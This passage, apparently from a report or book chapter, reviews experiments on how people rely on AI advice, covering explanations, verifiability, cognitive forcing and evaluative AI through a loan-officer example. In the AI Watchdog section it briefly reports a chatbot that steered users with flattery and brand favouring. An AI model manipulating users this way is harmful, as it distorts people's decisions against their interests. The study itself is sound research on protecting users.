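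The effect of combining people and AI also depended on which was better alone. Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 when people were better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same kind of display and a model that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the model, still below the model's own 73%. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the model, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

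Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed the pooled results, and the paper suggests that researchers should give them less attention. That goes a little too far, because the average covers many kinds of explanation and compares experiments that also differed in other ways. It would also hide the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found, in which explanations help when the output is right and hurt when it is wrong. The result is good evidence against expecting better decisions from just any explanation, but it can't show that every kind is useless.

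Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool experiments on generative AI, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes because most experiments had not tested the AI alone.

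This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Even if explanations caused the gain, they may have done so by leading people to accept more answers from an AI that outperformed them. The paper reports no similar benefit from explanations when the comparison is with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons.

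### A right prediction with a wrong reason

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the prediction is right. Suppose the baker really would default, and the model refuses her because of her debts, but the panel wrongly says the main reason is that she has lived at her address for only 14 months. An officer who knows that a recent move means little may overrule the refusal and lend her £20,000.

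Another officer accepts the refusal, which counts as a correct decision in the bank's test. That officer may then tell the baker to reapply after another year at the same address, even though her debts may be no lower by then. The officer may also start to treat a recent move as a warning sign in applications that never go through the model.

People seem to apply what they see in an explanation to new cases. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price each apartment before seeing the model's figure. People who had seen the two-fact formula with earlier apartments made first estimates closer to the model's than other participants did. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the formula's weights and were applying them themselves.

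That formula was faithful to the model, but people could presumably learn a false reason the same way, especially if it sounded plausible and the predictions beside it kept turning out right. A test that counts only correct decisions made with the panel on screen would miss this. The bank would also need officers to decide some files without the panel, both before they start using it and after several months.

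## The effort of checking and why it decides whether explanations help

A loan officer can catch the £9,000 error by opening the baker's bank statements, but this takes time, and most files contain no such error. Whether the officer checks depends on how much work it is and how likely a mistake seems, and an explanation can change both.

### When a check is worth making

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, treats a check as something the user buys. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, as the user sees it. (In the formula for assisted accuracy, a was the AI's true accuracy.) Let d be the chance that a check finds and fixes an error if there is one, V the value to the user of avoiding that error, and c the cost of the check in time and effort. Checking pays when:

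(1 − a)·d·V > c

Suppose a user believes the AI is right 90% of the time, a check fixes half of all errors, and avoiding an error is worth $10. A check is then worth 0.10 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.50, or one minute of the user's time at $30 an hour. If a fluent explanation raises the user's belief to 98%, a check seems worth only 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.10, or 12 seconds.

An explanation can therefore encourage or discourage checking. It can make checking cheaper, for example by linking the income figure to the bank statement behind it. If the link cuts the cost of a check from 80 cents to 20, a user who puts the AI's accuracy at 90% now has reason to check. But an explanation can also make checking seem needless by raising the user's confidence in the AI without making the AI more accurate. When a panel combines the link with fluent text that has this effect, the check costs 20 cents but seems worth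 only 10, so the officer doesn't click. If the AI is really right 90% of the time, the check is worth 50 cents, and skipping it loses an average of 30 cents per file.

V is the value to the person doing the checking. It may be much lower than the value to the bank, for instance if the officer never learns which refusals were wrong.

The chance d also has two parts, because people can spot an error without being able to fix it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let two people, Avery and Blake, always tell whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches only 55%.

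The model is useful if people roughly follow it, checking more when checking is easy and when more is at stake, even though nobody does this calculation for every file.

### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also drew its path through the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback first, so they had seen the AI make mistakes.

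The first experiment used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. When the suggested path wasn't drawn, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in the small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the drawn path saves. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path through it. A large maze takes much longer to solve, but its path is still quick to follow.

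The paper treats the result for small mazes as evidence that the path had no effect there. That conclusion is too strong, because the range of uncertainty included an effect as large as the one in the largest mazes. The same is true of the medium mazes, where the estimate leaned towards a benefit. The experiment is good evidence that the path helps with hard mazes, but only weak evidence that it doesn't help with easier ones.

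The second experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions ("left, up, right"). People who read the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path, in both medium and large mazes, and about as many as people who had no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the path, so the extra effort of following them is the most likely reason for the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later.

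In a small third experiment, the drawn path either stopped when it hit a wall or turned blue beyond it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. But the software could change the colour only because it could detect where the path broke the rules, and software that can detect this could reject the suggestion and search again. The closest a bank could come is to flag businesses whose rent exceeds their takings, which would make one kind of error obvious and leave the others as hard to find as before.

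In the fourth experiment, 114 people working on large mazes earned either one cent or 50 cents for each right answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents. The drawn path reduced overreliance here too.

The last experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Participants could do a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion, or for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The software adjusted the second offer until they had no clear preference. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. However, 100 credits were worth only ten cents at most. People may also have valued the path because it helped them finish sooner, whether or not they used it to catch mistakes.

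The experiments support the model's claims about effort and reward, but mazes suit those claims unusually well. A drawn path contains everything needed to check the answer, and every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as Shapley scores may not let users check a prediction in this way. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos notes that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task itself, and says that "maybe we need to build some."

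### Answers that a user can verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to a well-known computer science problem, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take extremely long, but checking one only requires looking at each link. Some factual answers are also easy to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. Highlighted praise in a film review, by contrast, doesn't settle whether the review is positive.

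Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed complementary performance, and those three showed it even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they count written arguments about law school test questions as impossible to verify, but interactive arguments about long texts as verifiable.

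Fok and Weld also describe limits to their own argument. If the AI's path goes through a wall, its reason is bad, but the exit it chose may still be right. A user who notices the flaw might reject a right answer, and even a user who doesn't has to solve the maze from scratch. A path to the AI's choice also doesn't help much when a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest, because the user can't see how long the other routes are. They conjecture that showing the shortest path to all three exits would solve this. That would work if the user could trust each path to be the shortest, but this is hard to check.

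The problem is deeper in lending because two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes, so no explanation lets the officer verify that the baker will default. The officer could still confirm from the bank statements that £9,000 is a month's takings, but nothing in the file would show that the lending model had learned from loans made during a recession. In the checking model, d is therefore high for errors about the takings and close to zero for errors from the training data, however clear the panel is.

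Fok and Weld also claim that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. An argument that doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer can still settle the question if the user can check it. This is true of a maze, where any valid path will do. Relying on such an argument is riskier on the loan screen. The officer can easily confirm "only 14 months at her current address" and may feel that the answer has been checked, even though this fact says almost nothing about whether the refusal is right.

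### A few seconds per explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people often only glanced at explanations. They asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of each student's grades, finances and family background. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. For each one, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw which data had mattered most to the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights on the table, a bar chart or a text.

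Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to make the final decision, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. This instruction was missed by 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test.

These people's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided within two seconds did no worse than the rest, so they were not simply careless. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer matched the AI's. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them.

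The checking model partly explains this. The AI's accuracy was about 73%. If its errors were independent of the participants' errors, an answer that a participant and the AI both gave would be right about 84% of the time, so checking it would be worth less. But about 16% of these shared answers would still be wrong, and participants would catch almost none of them, since in the study they abandoned an answer that the AI had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

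Spending longer on an explanation did not necessarily mean checking it. With a text explanation, people took four times as long as with no explanation and were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Participants with no experience of AI who read texts switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of disagreements) as when it was right (76.7%). The texts described how much each item in the table had mattered to the AI, which gave readers little to check the suggestion against. Readers had so little chance of catching an error that ignoring the text may have been a sensible use of time.

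### Evidence within reach

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have a source to check an AI's answers against. An AI had extracted facts from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong, and 162 people judged which were right. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

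| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the two rows above them and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the number of errors people caught differed greatly. The passages saved time without making people miss more errors, but led them to reject more right answers. The AI explanations saved even more time, but people who read them caught only about 40% of the errors.

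The second route may explain part of this. Readers of the AI explanations rated their trust in the extracted answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article. The instructions had told them that a different AI would check each answer, so they had reason to think the checking had already been done. In fact, the researchers had asked the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its responses sometimes contained objections. These participants also had no access to the article, so we can't tell from the experiment how many saw no need to check and how many would have checked if they could.

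In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Two documents of evidence were one click away in the same window. Among participants who had no written explanation, 83% opened every document for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

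People seem to have read less of the evidence when they had written explanations, but the explanations did no measurable harm. People relied on 32% or 39% of the wrong verdicts with an explanation, depending on its type, and 36% without one. Several participants said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them find mistakes. These results suggest that an AI explanation is safer when shown with the source than when it replaces the source, though the two experiments used different tasks and neither compared the two arrangements directly.

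The high rate of opening documents may not carry over to ordinary work. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and each came with a certainty score that was often below 50%. In the checking model, a user who believes the AI is right half the time should be willing to put five times as much effort into a check as one who believes it is right 90% of the time.

### Shapes and arguments

In experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations helped with one task but not another. They first gave 27 master's students visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the students chose the missing panel from eight options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, either text or a heatmap. They could revise their answer after each step.

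| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

Students' confidence rose only at the last step, but their accuracy did not rise with it. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the result is consistent with the explanation making people more confident in an answer without helping them check it.

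The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text, a heatmap or the probability the AI gave each option. Every student did ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. None of the additions significantly improved students' accuracy compared with seeing only the answer. Students who saw texts corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

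If that difference is real, it could be because the text gave reasons for only one panel, and students had to translate those words back into shapes. The probabilities were often spread over several options, so students could see that the AI was unsure and which other panels to compare. Students still did not use all the information in the probabilities. A rule that took the AI's answer when its top two options were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's, scored higher than any group.

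But the group that saw texts got answers from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the group that saw probabilities got answers from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that six of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. The language model's four mistakes may just have been harder to notice.

In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right. Students who saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, while those who saw only its answers got 48.5%. They also corrected more of its errors than students who saw probabilities or explanations by human experts. The probabilities were less useful here because the model was often very confident in wrong answers. All four groups of 20 saw answers from the same model, so this comparison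 is cleaner than the one with the puzzles. Students with the written explanations also did better than the AI's 60%, but no group worked alone, so the experiment can't establish complementary performance.

Verifiability may explain the contrast. A student can check a written argument about a passage by finding the sentence that supports or contradicts it, whereas checking a written explanation of a shape puzzle means working through the puzzle again. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations work better in the same medium as the task.

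Putting the reasons into words was not enough. Bansal and colleagues also gave people written explanations for law school questions and found no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. The expert explanations in the new experiment came from that earlier study, and they again did less well.

Another possible cause is the difference in prompts. Cohen and colleagues asked the model for a short comment on every option in the law school questions, but only for an explanation of the best option in the puzzles. A student who reads a comment on each option may notice that the case for a rejected answer is stronger than the case for the chosen one. Like the paths to all three exits in Fok and Weld's maze, these comments would make an error easier to find even if no single comment proved anything.

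The two tasks also used different models, and ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations. To separate these causes, researchers could use one model and one set of law school questions, and show some students the model's reasons for the chosen option and others its reasons for every option. They would need many more than 20 people in each group.

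## Controlling when the advice appears

A loan officer who reads "refuse" first may see no reason to check the figures behind it, even if the screen links each one to its source. The bank could change when the recommendation appears, or what the officer must do before accepting it. Both are examples of cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or have to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

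### Five controls

| Control | On the loan screen | Mental step it should protect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The officer enters a decision, then sees "refuse" and can change it | Forming a view from the file alone |
| Timed delay | The recommendation appears after 30 seconds | Starting on the file before there is anything to agree with |
| Advice on request | The officer clicks to see the recommendation | Deciding whether help is needed |
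| Partial explanation | The panel gives the debts and the income but leaves the officer to compare them | Completing the reasoning, and so testing it |
| Questions | The panel asks, "Do these takings cover the rent?" | Looking for a reason the recommendation could be wrong |

An officer can get around any of these, for instance by looking at a phone for 30 seconds or entering "refuse" as the first answer every time. Giving advice on request is meant to make people think, but it could also reduce underreliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea.

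Even when the recommendation is held back, the software explains only its own choice and gives no help with the other options, as *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out. Designs that make no recommendation try to provide that help.

### Anchoring and first answers

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a figure or answer that someone else has supplied and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people tend to stop once they reach something plausible. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model this as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence. For the bakery, it would look like this:

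odds of approving = (evidence in the file)^α × (AI's output)^β × (prior view)^γ

Each term in brackets is a ratio showing how strongly that source favours approving over refusing. An unbiased person has exponents of 1. Anchoring on the AI raises β above 1, and confirmation bias (giving too much weight to what one already believes) raises γ above 1.

Suppose the file favours approving the baker by 3 to 1, the model's output favours refusing by 2 to 1, and the officer starts with no view. The odds in favour of approving are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the officer should approve. If β, the weight the officer gives the output, is 2, the odds are 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75, and the officer refuses.

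Answering first keeps the AI from influencing the officer's initial view, but it can cause the opposite error. Suppose another officer misreads the file and enters "refuse", with odds of 2 to 1 against approving. The model then recommends approval, and its output favours approval by 3 to 1. The odds in favour of approving should become 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, but if γ is 2 they become 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, and the officer keeps the wrong answer.

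Rastogi and colleagues found that giving people more time reduced anchoring even though they saw the AI's prediction from the start. Extra time may therefore help after the advice appears as well as before it.

Some evidence also suggests that experts favour advice that fits what they already think. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists had more trust in an AI's recommendations for prioritising patients, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Agreement is a fair reason for confidence, so this is a mistake only if psychologists give too little weight to recommendations they disagree with.

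In the experiment reported in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, they dropped 94 of the 203 right answers they had given alone (46%). When it was right, they still ended up wrong on 281 of the 481 questions they had first got wrong (58%). Answering first did not make people good at telling when to change their minds. The paper interprets its results as overreliance, but the 58% figure points to underreliance.

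### Three forcing designs against ordinary explanations

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made the right suggestion 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so people who looked carefully at the photograph might notice the error.

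Some participants worked without the AI. Others used one of two ordinary designs, which showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI's confidence was low. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation but made people click to see it, answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each participant used two designs, with a dozen scored meals per design.

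| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people found the right ingredient to remove more than three times as often with forcing as without it, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. The three forcing designs (a delay, a first answer from the user, and a button) did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

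Overall accuracy was no better with forcing than with ordinary explanations. Since people caught more of the AI's errors with forcing, they must have done worse when the AI was right, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of meals, so the table implies that when it was right, people found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people's accuracy in each case stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 72 = 65.6% with ordinary explanations and 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 67 = 63.0% with forcing. The five-point loss when the AI is right could be partly chance, but it shows why forcing on every case is a doubtful policy when the AI is usually right.

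Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. Better evidence of a trade-off is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The effort may have put people off, but this correlation could also arise because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

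Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher group and from 3% to 6% in the lower group (not a significant rise). They conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But the gains were similar on the simpler measure, finding the main source of carbohydrates (8% to 29% in the higher group and 9% to 26% in the lower). The greater benefit for people who enjoy thinking is therefore plausible but not well established. Trust and liking fell significantly with forcing only in the higher group.

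### Partial explanations, questions and warnings

In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong describes an earlier experiment that he and colleagues ran on partial explanations. Participants engaged with the explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the same experiment as showing that partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones. The checking model may explain this result. If a full explanation makes an answer easy to check, leaving out part of it makes checking harder. A gap is more likely to help if the user can fill it easily, as an officer can by comparing two figures.

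Chen, Luo and Sra compared six mechanisms, with 18 people in each group. After answering alone and again with the AI's suggestion, participants saw one of the following and answered a third time:

- a written explanation
- a visual explanation
- confidence levels for the AI and for the participant
- a request to state their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI
- a chart of their past performance and the AI's

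Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw confidence levels (p = .004). It did not clearly rise among people who answered the AI's questions (p = .302) or stated their own confidence (p = .674), though both tasks required more thought. The paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about whether written or visual explanations helped. Its text says trust fell significantly after the questions, but its table shows that fall for the performance charts.

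These results are weak grounds for choosing a design. A significant gain in one group but not in another does not show that the first mechanism works better, and 18 people is a small group. Everyone had also answered twice before the mechanism appeared. A question that would make an officer look at the takings before deciding may do little once the officer has confirmed a refusal.

*AI Watchdog* tested forcing in a conversation, where advice comes in many small pieces. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them with tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. They followed the manipulative advice 71.7% of the time without protection and 53.7% when a warning appeared beside it. When the warning also required a written reply, compliance was not measurably lower than without any protection. The researchers suggest that writing may have taken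 attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people per group, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing failed to correct the influence of a biased AI. But Danry and colleagues, whom it also cites, found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. An extra step does not reliably help people, so a designer needs to know whether it directs them to evidence that could expose the AI's error.

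### When "I don't know" disappears

An officer who is unsure about the baker can ask for more documents instead of approving or refusing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studies how an AI's answer affects this kind of restraint. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

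In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used saved answers. People declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

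Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. In the last two, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. These two experiments differed in whether people had to request the advice or saw it automatically:

| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
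|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Displayed, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Displayed, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having to request the advice gave people little protection. Without money at stake, they asked for it on 5.27 of the six questions on average. In the first row, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. About 30 points of the increase came from people answering when they would otherwise have declined, and the other 17 came from people giving fewer right answers.

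Financial incentives partly helped. People who could request advice did so less often (4.53 times out of six), and those with AI gave more right answers and declined to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. At the rates in the second row, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, someone without it would lose about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

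Inflated confidence may explain why the incentive did not have a larger effect. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they believed that figure, answering would have seemed worthwhile. A penalty gives people a reason to be careful but doesn't help them recognize when the answer on the screen is bad.

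Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants had no easy way to know that. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right had grounds to expect a right answer here too. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

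The experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that people will give up "I don't know" for an answer that deserves no confidence, and that some will abandon answers they could have got right alone. They cannot show how much AI lowers accuracy in ordinary use, because anyone who copies a wrong answer will be wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, answering more questions would mostly be an improvement. The experiments also don't establish whether people would give up "I don't know" as often if the advice were usually right, or if they were deciding about something they knew well.

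This gives the bank a reason to count how often officers ask for more documents, as well as how often they are right. If officers almost stop requesting bank statements when the screen shows "refuse", they may be treating the recommendation as a substitute for the missing evidence.

### Saving friction for the cases that need it

De Jong worries mainly that friction will not last in a workplace. Professionals may ignore a step they consider pointless, or learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking. Employers who measure speed have little reason to keep the step, especially if a rival product gives the same advice faster. For a loan officer with sixty files, a 30-second wait on each would add half an hour.

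Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that people in high-stakes jobs may be more willing to accept forcing, because it most helps people who already tend to reason things through. But in the meal experiment, those people liked forcing less than others did. An expert who can judge the advice directly may reasonably find it tedious to have to answer first.

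Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 12 of the 60 files, and the software can flag 15 files that include 8 of those errors. If forcing had the effects estimated from the meal experiment (19 points better when the AI is wrong, 5 points worse when it is right), using it on every file would gain about 2.3 correct decisions and lose 2.4. Using it only on the flagged files would gain about 1.5 and lose 0.4, and would take a quarter of the time.

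This depends on finding the right files. Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence. This helped them move away from predictions that were both wrong and uncertain, but they performed about as well overall with other ways of dividing the time. A trigger based on low confidence would also miss the baker's file if the £9,000 typing error led the model to recommend refusal with high confidence. The bank would do better to add other triggers, such as rent that exceeds takings, or a loan large enough to make a mistake expensive.

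De Jong raises another difficulty with adapting friction to the person: the software has to assess professionals' competence, and it takes some control away from them. Triggers based on the file avoid this, but officers may come to treat a file without a pause as safe. The bank could check for this by adding pauses to a few randomly chosen unflagged files and seeing whether officers catch more errors in them than in other unflagged files. The test would need to run for months, because most studies of these controls last a single session and cannot show whether people keep thinking once the pause has become routine.

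## Showing evidence for each option without a recommendation

Delaying a recommendation to refuse a loan still leaves the loan officer with one answer to accept or reject. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller argues that decision aids should often omit the recommendation and show evidence for and against each option, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

### The case against recommending

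Miller describes two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind and points out the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence about which friend leads to better decisions, and Miller expects people to choose less work when they can.

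A loan officer who sees a recommendation must judge both whether the baker will default and whether the software's reasoning is sound. The reasons printed under "refuse" mostly address the second question and give no support to an officer who suspects that the baker would repay. Miller, who builds on data/frame theory, wants software to help people test the frames they already have in mind.

He cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. The study supports showing people counter-evidence. It gives weaker support for hiding the recommendation, because a trainee could test a machine's conclusion in the same way.

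### The bakery file in both designs

| | Recommendation with reasons | Evidence for each option |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees first | "Refuse", with a 31% risk | The file and two outcomes to explore: default and repayment |
| What the officer does first | Judges the recommendation | Chooses an outcome to examine |
| What the panel shows | The missed payments and high debt behind the refusal | The same two facts as evidence for default, and eight years in business as evidence for repayment |
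| If the officer leans towards lending | The panel defends the refusal | The panel shows what supports lending and what counts against it |

Miller's example is an interface for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor clicks on one to see the evidence. Bleeding and scarring are listed as evidence for basal cell carcinoma, and itching and an asymmetric shape as evidence against it.

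A bank would find it harder to draw up the list of options. Software can work out which facts point to default because the bank's records show who defaulted. But the records don't include which past refusals came from typing errors or a stay in hospital, so the software can't calculate evidence for those explanations, and the officer would still have to think of them.

### Calculating the weight of evidence

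Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose explaining predictions with the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure. It compares how common a fact is under two hypotheses:

weight of evidence for default = log [P(fact | default) / P(fact | repayment)]

A positive weight supports default and a negative one supports repayment. With logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds. The figures for the baker might be:

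| Fact | Share of defaulters | Share of repayers | Ratio | Weight for default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | 30% | 10% | 3 | +1.58 |
| High debt | 50% | 25% | 2 | +1.00 |
| Eight years in business | 40% | 60% | 2/3 | −0.58 |
| Total | | | 4 | +2.00 |

The total of two points multiplies the odds of default by four. If one applicant in ten defaults, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. In logarithms:

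log odds after = log odds before + weight of evidence

−1.17 = −3.17 + 2.00

The evidence favours default, but the baker will probably repay because most applicants do. An officer who saw only the weights could easily miss this. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues keep the starting odds separate for that reason, though some of the ten machine learning practitioners who tried their tool struggled with the idea. A loan screen would need to state plainly that nine in ten applicants repay.

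When the only outcomes are default and repayment, a second panel adds no information, because the weights for repayment are the weights for default with the signs reversed. Separate panels become informative when there are three or more outcomes, such as default, late repayment and repayment on time.

### How a recommendation gets back in

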